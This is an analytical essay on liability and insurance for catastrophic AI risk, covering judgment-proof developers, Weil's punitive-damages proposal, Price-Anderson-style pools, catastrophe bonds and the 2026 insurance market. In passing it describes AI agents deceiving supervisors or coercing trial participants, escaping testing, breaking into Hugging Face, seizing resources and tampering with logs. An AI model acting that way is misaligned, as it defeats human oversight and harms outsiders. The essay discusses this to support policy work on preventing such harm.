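Even a law that held developers liable for every accident could not make them pay more than they have. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company has too little reason to avoid accidents. In the paper's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

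### The arithmetic of a company that cannot pay

Suppose a company has assets A and each year has a probability p of causing harm H. The expected harm each year is p × H. The company's expected liability is p times the smaller of A and H, because victims cannot collect more than the company has.

Suppose, using invented figures, that A is $100 billion, H is $1 trillion and p is 0.1 per cent. Expected harm is then $1 billion a year (0.001 × $1 trillion), but expected liability is only $100 million (0.001 × $100 billion). Other people bear the remaining $900 million a year in expected harm, and the company pays nothing for it.

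Suppose a better containment system would halve the chance of the accident and cost $200 million a year. It would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year, but the company would save only $50 million in expected liability, so it has no financial reason to build the system. In Shavell's model, the right amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, which means the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A company whose assets are a tenth of the harm stops spending sooner, when its last dollar still prevents ten dollars of expected harm, and a company with small enough assets takes no care at all.

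The company will also take on projects it should not. Shavell imagines an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and so builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. Similarly, a developer with the figures above would train a model that earned it $300 million a year, even though the expected harm was $1 billion.

Once damages exceed a company's assets, the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would already bankrupt the company, so it would pay nothing more for further deaths.

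Shavell found that having too few assets to pay damages reduces a company's care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes due care is not liable under negligence. Suppose the containment system cost $70 million a year instead of $200 million. Under strict liability, building it would still save the company only $50 million, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, if courts treated the system as part of reasonable care, the company would save the full $100 million and would build it. This counts against using strict liability alone for the largest risks. But the advantage of negligence depends on the company knowing what courts will require, which is not yet settled for frontier AI.

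A is hard to estimate for a frontier developer because much of the company's market value rests on future sales. Shareholders could lose all of that value in a catastrophe, which gives them some reason for caution, but victims could not collect it.

One remedy is to make more money available for damages. Courts or legislatures could extend liability to a parent company, but if that doubled the available assets to $200 billion, liability would still not deter $800 million a year of expected harm. Legislatures could also require minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may shut out companies that should be allowed to operate. A company might easily afford the $1 billion a year of expected harm in the example without having $1 trillion in assets.

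### Weil's remedy: charging for the catastrophe in advance

Weil's article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. It would do this through punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish and deter. When a developer caused a smaller accident that it could pay for, the court would also charge it for the risk of the catastrophe that the accident showed was possible.

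Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer presumably thought the system was safe and could not have been sure that any failure would be this limited. Weil would make the developer pay for the participants' injuries and for the risk it took that the system would do something far worse.

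Suppose the company in the invented example also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a related accident that does $100 million of harm. To make up the missing $900 million a year, a court would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages for each such accident ($900 million ÷ 0.01), or 900 times the compensation. The company would then expect to pay for all the harm it was likely to cause.

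Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing this bill among victims:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award in one victim's case. N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for ($900 million in the example). CP is the victim's compensation ($100 million), and CT is the total compensation the developer could expect to pay ($1 million, or 1 per cent of $100 million). Leaving aside the last term, the award is $900 million × 100, or $90 billion.

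CT must be an expected value, set before anyone knows whether the accident will happen. Weil defines it this way but then suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. In the example, that would make CT $100 million and the punitive award only $900 million. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident, the company would expect to pay $9 million a year in punitive damages, a hundredth of what the scheme requires.

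The last term adjusts for how closely precautions against the two harms are linked. EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the victim's injury, or how much that risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by 10 per cent, the elasticity is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the accidents the developer could pay for.

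Suppose the company could have two kinds of $100 million accident, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. In one, an agent deceives its supervisors, and the elasticity is 1. In the other, an agent deletes a customer's records through an ordinary bug, and the elasticity is 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the formula gives $75 billion for the deception and $15 billion for the bug. The expected total is still $900 million a year, but the company has five times as much to gain from preventing the deception.

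The company could only just pay the $90 billion award in the simpler example. If the chance of the warning accident were below about 0.9 per cent, the award would have to exceed the company's assets, and the company would be judgment-proof against the punitive damages too.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts could not award damages close to 900 times the compensation under present law. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are much harder to prove than negligence. A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI was reckless to resume its July tests, but many accidents would provide no evidence of recklessness.

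The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. The leading case is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer refused to settle claims against a driver for his policy limit of $50,000, and a jury then found him liable for more than three times that. He and his wife sued the insurer for bad faith and fraud, and Utah's courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the punitive award was unconstitutionally excessive. It declined to set a fixed limit but wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. When the compensation is substantial, the limit may be as low as the compensation itself.

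Utah's highest court defended the award partly because the insurer's conduct was so well hidden that courts would punish it in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this argument "had little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells". Weil uses reasoning similar to the Utah court's when he argues that damages should rise to cover harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

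An earlier case helps Weil more. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), a company had made a bad-faith claim to another's oil and gas rights. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, a ratio of 526 to 1. It compared the award with the loss the victim would have suffered if the scheme had succeeded, which brought the ratio down to about 10 to 1, so a court may count harm that did not occur when it reviews punitive damages.

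In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a $79.5 million punitive award to a smoker's widow and held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Jurors may consider the danger to others when they judge how blameworthy the conduct was, but only actual or potential harm to the plaintiff can count toward the size of the award. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to a lawsuit over a smaller accident, so this ruling is at least as serious a problem for Weil as the limit on ratios.

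The limits are not absolute. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, an article from a plaintiffs' law firm, reports that the award against Philip Morris ultimately stood at 97 times the compensation. That case involved deliberate deceit about a deadly product. Even that ratio would provide only about a ninth of the deterrence needed in the example.

| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | Award after a $100 million accident | Expected cost to the company each year |
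|---|---|---|
| 1 (possible limit for substantial compensation) | $100 million | $1 million |
| 9 (highest single-digit ratio) | $900 million | $9 million |
| 97 (*Philip Morris*) | $9.7 billion | $97 million |
| 900 (Weil's remedy) | $90 billion | $900 million |

Weil accepts that courts are unlikely to adopt his idea. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, he says the economists Polinsky and Shavell had already urged courts, without success, to base punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability. He looks instead to state legislatures, which could abolish the malice requirement for AI cases. He thinks a statute might satisfy the Constitution's fair notice requirement, because developers would know in advance what they might owe.

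A statute would help give defendants notice, and the Supreme Court also compares punitive awards with the civil penalties that legislatures have set. But a statute would not remove the objection in *Philip Morris* that a defendant cannot defend itself against the claims of absent victims. It would also be hard to pass. Weil concedes in the AXRP interview that legislation on tort law nearly always makes suing harder. He is more hopeful about passing one if politicians are considering bans on large training runs, because making developers pay for harm would then look like the moderate option.

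### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

If the law did allow such awards, a jury would have to estimate p and H. Weil suggests using model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. For each route to catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that the model was capable of following it, and the chance that a capable model would do so. If they put the first at 10 per cent and the second at 1 per cent, that route would have a probability of 0.1 per cent. Multiplying each route's probability by its harm and adding the results would give a minimum for the total risk, since experts may have overlooked some routes.

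Small disagreements about these probabilities would greatly change the award. If the jury in the running example put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the punitive damages would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion. At 1 per cent they would rise to $900 billion. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check these probability estimates against.

Weil replies in the AXRP interview that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, which is also hard to measure. He says they would hear experts from both sides, and their errors would not matter much unless they were biased in one direction. But overestimates can fully offset underestimates only if the company can pay them. If half of juries awarded $9 billion and half $171 billion, the average would be the correct $90 billion, but the company could pay only up to its $100 billion in assets, so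 it would expect to pay $54.5 billion per accident.

Hindsight is another difficulty. An accident suggests that a model was more dangerous than people had thought, but it also makes a catastrophe from that model less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil wants the jury to disregard both effects and ask how a reasonable developer would have estimated the risk when it decided to train or release the model. In the interview he concedes that the accident may still show what the developer should have known. Jurors would struggle to use it that way without letting it raise their own estimate of the risk.

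The economist Robin Hanson has proposed leaving juries less discretion by setting punitive damages with a fixed formula. Damages would rise with the number of listed warning signs present in an accident, such as a system improving itself. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree. The criticism is fair, but developers and insurers could predict an award under Hanson's formula more easily than one based on competing expert testimony.

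### Catastrophes without warning accidents

The remedy also depends on smaller accidents coming first, though Weil argues that there need not be many. If a law was already in force and developers thought a warning accident was likely, fear of a huge damages award would make them careful, ideally enough to prevent any accident. He expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves by failing, perhaps because they try to seize resources before they can succeed, or because they pursue a narrow goal without trying to avoid detection.

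Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do serious damage without being caught. Weil agreed that this was uncertain and said he did not know how often near misses would occur. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says that his mechanism would not work for dangers that are unlikely to produce warnings.

The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's other losses of control are some evidence that warnings occur. But when a developer loses control of an agent and no one is injured, no one has a reason to sue. These incidents were also escapes from testing, so they are weak evidence about other routes to catastrophe. For example, a criminal who stole a model's weights to help design a biological weapon might give no sign of it until the attack.

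Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula partly guards against this by raising the award per accident as accidents become rarer. Suppose the company patched its agents so that the $100 million accident became half as likely, but did nothing about the catastrophe. The award for each accident would double to $180 billion, so expected punitive damages would stay the same if the company could pay in full. But it has only $100 billion, so its expected payment for these accidents would fall from $901 million to $500 million a year, saving it about $400 million without making anyone safer from the catastrophe. If it prevented the smaller accidents altogether, it would never pay punitive damages.

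Weil acknowledged the problem in a reply to readers and said the elasticity term should therefore be weighted heavily. He also described a stricter condition than the formula's, under which punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduced the larger one. This would stop courts from rewarding superficial fixes. But if the cheapest way to prevent every accident a company could pay for did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, courts could not award punitive damages, and the catastrophe would again go undeterred.

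### When nobody is left to sue

No one could sue for damages after human extinction, or after a disaster that left no functioning courts. Weil includes both among the harms developers should pay for in advance, but American law has no sensible way to value extinction.

When someone dies through another's fault, the estate can sue for losses the person suffered before death, such as medical bills and pain. Close relatives can sue for what the death cost them. Weil explains in the AXRP interview that in almost every state, nobody can recover for the value the person's life had to that person. If everyone died at once and without pain, there would be no medical bills and no bereaved relatives, so the damages would be zero. Weil doubts that a court would follow the logic that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

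One alternative is to value each life at about $10 million, as American regulators do when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. Eight billion lives would then be worth $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $80 billion. Weil describes a developer that takes such a chance in return for a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion. The expected gain of $50 billion makes the gamble attractive to the company, even though the expected cost to the world is larger.

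To deter it through punitive damages, courts would have to collect $80 billion on average from smaller accidents. If a smaller accident had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the award would have to be $8 trillion.

Shavell recommends safety regulation as one response to the judgment-proof problem, because a regulator can require precautions before an activity begins, regardless of the company's assets. He cautions that regulation is limited by what the regulator knows, and that a company that follows the rules still pays nothing for the remaining risk. But a regulator could refuse to permit a training run without waiting for a smaller accident or agreeing on a monetary value for human extinction.

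## Insurance, liability caps and shared pools

A company that could not pay for a catastrophe by itself can share the cost with insurers, its competitors or the government. American law spreads the cost of nuclear accidents in all three ways under the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed the Act in 1957, when utilities were unwilling to build reactors that might bankrupt them. Several proposals for insuring frontier AI now borrow from it.

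### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

The Act first makes a reactor's owner responsible for all damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims have little need to prove carelessness.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the US nuclear industry covers damage from accidents. Each plant must carry the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay a retrospective premium, collected after the accident. The premium can reach about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge. The insurance and premiums total about $16.3 billion, and the industry's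 liability is capped at that amount.

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor did $20 billion of damage to the public. The layers would pay as follows.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The plant's insurer | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.8 billion |
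| Damage beyond the cap | Nobody, unless Congress acts | $3.7 billion |

According to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, the Act commits Congress to "thoroughly review" any accident whose damages exceed the cap and to take necessary action. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specify where the extra money would come from.

Victims would also have to wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, the pool could collect only about $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to collect the standard premiums. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a federal court must approve a plan for prioritizing claims once payments pass 15 per cent of the funds.

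The largest test of the system so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurance pools had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

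Three Mile Island is good evidence that the system can pay modest claims quickly. But claims from an American nuclear accident have never exceeded the first layer of coverage, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion for another owner's accident.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The Congressional Research Service uses the 2011 Fukushima disaster as a comparison. Three reactors released radiation, causing more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because the owners would pay into the pool once for each of the three reactors. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion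 or more.

The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $90 billion of damage. The part above a $16.3 billion cap is $73.7 billion, so the free protection is worth about $740,000 a year. That is less than the average premium for the first $500 million of cover at a single-reactor site, which is about $1.1 million. If the chance were one in 10,000, the protection would be worth about $7.4 million a year, far more than the premium.

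Supporters answer that victims get a secure source of compensation, perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to the taxpayer. They could add that removing the cap would not give a utility any more money. Japan places no limit on a reactor owner's liability, but Fukushima's owner still needed the government's help. These points support having a pool, but Congress could keep the pool without the cap and make the owner at fault pay whatever the pool did not cover.

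For accidents whose damages a utility could pay, the pool weakens deterrence more than the cap does. Under ordinary tort law, a utility with $30 billion in assets would pay the full $20 billion in the example. Under Price-Anderson, it pays its insurance premiums and about $166 million for its reactor, the same amount per reactor as every other owner. It still has strong reasons to be careful, because it would lose the plant and have to decontaminate the site. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for that cleanup. An AI developer whose model attacked somebody else's computers might lose nothing comparable, so an AI version of the pool would need some other way to keep each member careful.

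### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

The AI proposal closest to Price-Anderson comes from Cristian Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends special rules for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. A statute might define them by their cost, the type of failure or what they damage, such as critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable, and no one else would be liable. The law would require the developer to carry insurance and would cap its liability well above what it could pay from its own assets.

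The developer would pay premiums every year, and its insurer would pay the victims after an accident. Trout expects the developer to become safer, partly because the premiums would reflect risk and partly because the insurer would inspect and advise it. He also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Such a company would have to pay premiums based on the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than its own.

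With channelling, victims would not have to work out which company counts as the operator, a question the Anthropic tests raised. The developer would always count as the operator in an accident severe enough to fall under Trout's rules. A statute could extend this rule to accidents involving stolen weights, much as Price-Anderson covers theft and sabotage of nuclear fuel in transit.

If only the developer is liable, however, a power company that ignored the developer's warnings and let an agent control its grid would owe the victims nothing. Trout replies that developers can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than their customers, especially as models become more autonomous. This argument is convincing for flaws in the model but much less so for a customer's decision about what the model may control.

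Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers take more care, and thinks they would scale back their activity instead. But scaling back is the right response if an activity's expected harm is greater than its benefits. The developer in the earlier example has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Even with full insurance up to a $200 billion cap, its expected liability would be $200 million a year, only a fifth of the $1 billion expected harm.

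Buying that much insurance is also impossible at present. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, judge that private insurers could pay for catastrophes costing the low tens of billions, though with strain. Price-Anderson requires only as much insurance in its first layer as the market will sell. An AI law could do the same, but then most of the money for a $200 billion accident would have to come from other sources.

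### Making rival developers share the cost

Other developers are one possible source of funds. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) borrows from the associations that American states use to protect policyholders. When an insurer fails, the association collects money from the surviving insurers and pays the claims. In Friedman's version, a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay until it had nothing left, and all the other frontier developers would pay the rest.

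This order of payment deters better than Price-Anderson's. The nuclear pool starts paying at $500 million, when the owner at fault may still be rich, whereas under Friedman's proposal the developer would lose everything first. Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer could be counterproductive if the developer was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. He therefore considers earlier triggers, such as a fixed sum, and suggests making the rivals' payments a loan that the developer must repay.

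Friedman hopes the threat of shared liability would make developers watch one another. Suppose the developer in the example has four rivals, each also worth $100 billion. The $200 million containment system, which halves the risk, would save the developer only $50 million. With shared liability, it would also save each rival $50 million. The total saving of $250 million exceeds the cost, so the five companies would gain by paying for the system together. Friedman suggests they might agree on audits and share safety tools, with an antitrust exemption if necessary.

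The bargain is fragile because an AI catastrophe would probably cut the value of every AI company. If the rivals' assets fell by half, the total saving would be $150 million and the system would no longer be worth building. Even if their assets kept their full value, the five companies could pay only half of a $1 trillion loss.

Friedman would divide the bill according to each company's riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model parameter count and revenue. These are easy to measure but are poor indicators of how carefully a company works. A developer that improved its containment without shrinking its models would still owe its rivals' victims the same amount.

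Nuclear owners monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and circulate good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored the Institute's warnings. The Institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. AI developers compete for customers and staff much more directly than utilities do, so they would be far more reluctant to let rivals inspect an unreleased model. They might accept inspection by an independent body that kept its findings confidential.

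### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would use some or all of the money to fund payouts, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended.

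The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would demand another 8 to 12 per cent, four to six times the expected loss, because nobody knows the true risk. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The upper figure equals the insurance on one American nuclear site. AI Frontiers' commentators think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by legal mandates.

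The yearly payment would depend on a safety rating, with safer developers paying less. The suggested price difference would be a weak incentive. A developer with $100 million of cover would pay $10 million a year at the lowest rate and $14 million at the highest, and saving $4 million a year would not persuade a developer to build a $200 million containment system. The public disclosure and outside audits needed for a rating might improve safety more than the price difference would.

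Deciding when the bond should pay is also difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set quantity of resources, would be faster, but the event might not involve any serious harm. The proposal would combine the two, so that the event moves money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. Agents can also tamper with their logs, as OpenAI's did in July, so investors and victims might well argue over whether the event had occurred.

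Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually bring down the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would hurt AI shares, so bondholders would lose money when their other investments were falling too. According to the proposal, they could offset this by betting against technology shares, and if the bonds still didn't sell, that would suggest the risk is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Poor sales might also mean that investors couldn't price the risk.

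### The government as insurer of last resort

Only a government could pay for the largest disasters, and it would come under great pressure to do so even if it had not promised to. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that the government should therefore cover the losses that private insurers can't, and charge developers for this protection in advance. Developers would pay a fee, based on the expected cost of those losses, for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

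This can deter harm that liability cannot, because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. Suppose the developer in the example carries out one large training run a year. Its liability already covers $100 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, so the fee would be $900 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $450 million in fees and $50 million in expected liability, well over the cost of a $200 million containment system. The government could charge a fee for the risk of human extinction in the same way, although Trout acknowledges that no government would be left to pay afterwards.

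The fee would have to depend on what developers did. Trout criticises the indemnity fees the government used to charge nuclear plants, which it calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed numbers. Once an owner had chosen the plant's size, being more careful did not reduce the fee. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms. He also mentions individual fees for each developer, and the incentive to build better containment depends on them.

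The government would regularly survey experts, including the developers' own, to estimate the risks. Trout would reward them with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns more if it is more common than the experts predicted. For example, if the experts predict on average that 10 per cent of the group will put the chance of a disaster above one in 1,000, and 25 per cent do, that answer scores well. In theory, an expert who believes that enough of the others are answering honestly earns most by doing the same.

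Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and making sure most of the experts are independent. The method can discourage lying but can't correct honest mistakes. If most experts believed a disaster was ten times less likely than it was, the fee would be ten times too low.

Trout proposes spending some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. The total grant is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would get $16 million in total, of which the government would pay $12 million. A project with $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money. The formula would help fund research that benefits all developers but that none has enough reason to fund alone.

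Government insurance can also make companies careless, and nuclear law offers a partial remedy. The Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. In exchange, the department can fine them for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly and wilfully breaking the safety rules. A government that insured AI developers could insist on similar powers.

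Trout and colleagues would combine most of these sources of money. Private insurers would pay first, followed by an industry mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) and catastrophe bonds, and the government would cover the largest losses. They want these arrangements in place before a disaster because of what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover, halting major construction projects and grounding airlines until governments stepped in. They suggest that an AI disaster that caused about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion if insurers, customers and investors all pulled back. That is a worst-case scenario, and many of the report's authors work for insurers or brokers that would benefit from a larger market.

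### What developers can buy in late 2026

The private layer of insurance hardly exists yet. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million of losses from errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Wall Street Journal, via Hindustan Times, October 2026). That would probably have covered the clean-up at Hugging Face, but it is only 0.005% of a $1 trillion loss. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the newspaper that the biggest developers could afford billions of dollars of cover but that such cover "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing a shortage, but the chief executive of the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk also said there was too little available.

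Developers and their customers do have ordinary business policies. Most neither include nor exclude AI explicitly, which insurers call silent cover. Aon, another broker, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is in such policies. An insurer may well pay a claim under silent cover, but the claim could also end up in court. For example, a general liability policy covers accidental injury and property damage, so an insurer might argue that an AI agent's deliberate break-in was not an accident.

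Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. According to the National Law Review, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and finished work. No court has yet ruled on how broadly such exclusions apply. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

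Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include one, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. In October, Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Allen (2026) shares the concern in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* and proposes four policy measures to build up the market.

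American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but Price-Anderson provides replacement coverage for families near a reactor. Nothing comparable replaces the coverage that CG 40 47 removes. Some insurers do sell policies specifically for AI, and Cowbell plans to start offering one on 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law describes policies whose definitions limit coverage to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude any system the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

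RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) compares AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, while lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. RAND found that businesses were adopting AI quickly but the market for insuring it remained fragmented, with some insurers excluding AI losses, some covering them and others not mentioning them. It also identified five ways AI could cause many losses at once across different types of insurance.

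The study is a better guide to insurance for ordinary businesses than for frontier developers. The filings come from state-licensed insurers, but companies with large or unusual risks often buy cover from specialist insurers outside that system. A count of past incidents also provides little information about catastrophes, because none have occurred.

### Why one model's failure is hard to insure

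Insurers make money by pooling losses that rarely happen together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million, so it needs roughly that much capital.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a flaw in it will harm them all. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, but it will usually pay nothing and occasionally pay $1 billion. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting their capital at risk, the first insurer needs about $11,000 from each customer ($10 million in total for claims and $1 million for investors). The second needs about $60,000 ($10 million and $50 million), although each customer is no more likely to have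 a claim.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. A failure by one of these companies could therefore harm many insured customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such failures for now. This would protect the insurers, but it would leave the affected customers without cover, and they would have to sue a developer that may have very little insurance itself.

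Insurers also have trouble learning from past claims because AI agents improve so quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. An insurer that set its price for agents capable of one-hour tasks could be covering eight-hour tasks a year later. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to price policies using tests of the customer's current system, as cyber insurers do when they hire people to probe a network for weaknesses.

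### Whether insurers can regulate AI developers

Supporters of AI insurance often argue that insurers will make developers safer. In 1894, American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards, and they later paid for crash tests that rated cars. But insurance also gives people less reason to avoid losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore asks when insurance makes people take more care than liability alone would.

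His answer depends first on whether developers were taking too little care to begin with, since insurance cannot improve on care that was already sufficient. It also depends on whether the insurer can outweigh the moral hazard by inspecting, pricing each customer's risk, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Whether the insurer can do so varies with the risk, the customer, the insurer and the amount of competition.

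Trout concludes that insurers can contribute most on catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. When a chatbot gives its users bad advice, the developer may lose customers as well as lawsuits, so it has two reasons to fix the problem. Hugging Face, as an outsider, could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. Trout gives several other reasons why frontier developers are likely to take too little care, including a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it.

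The judgment-proof problem strengthens his case for concentrating on catastrophes. If a developer has $100 billion in assets, insurance for its first $10 billion of losses covers harm the developer would otherwise pay for itself, so it may become less careful. Insurance for losses above $100 billion covers harm the developer could not pay for, and the premium gives it a new reason to reduce that risk. A law that required small policies for everyday harms could therefore make developers less careful.

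Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to appear without government intervention. He wants a law requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialist mutual. If several insurers competed, each might cut its prices to win business and leave the others to pay for research. He would also bar developers from relying on a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the developer would still be covering losses with its own money.

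The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Trout's review also records cases in which insurers underpriced risks to gain customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes and hide information. His most encouraging precedent is nuclear power, where engineers from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, inspect plants. But the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, neither of which is an insurer, also evaluate plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurance. No one has tested Trout's framework on frontier developers, because the mutual he describes doesn't exist.

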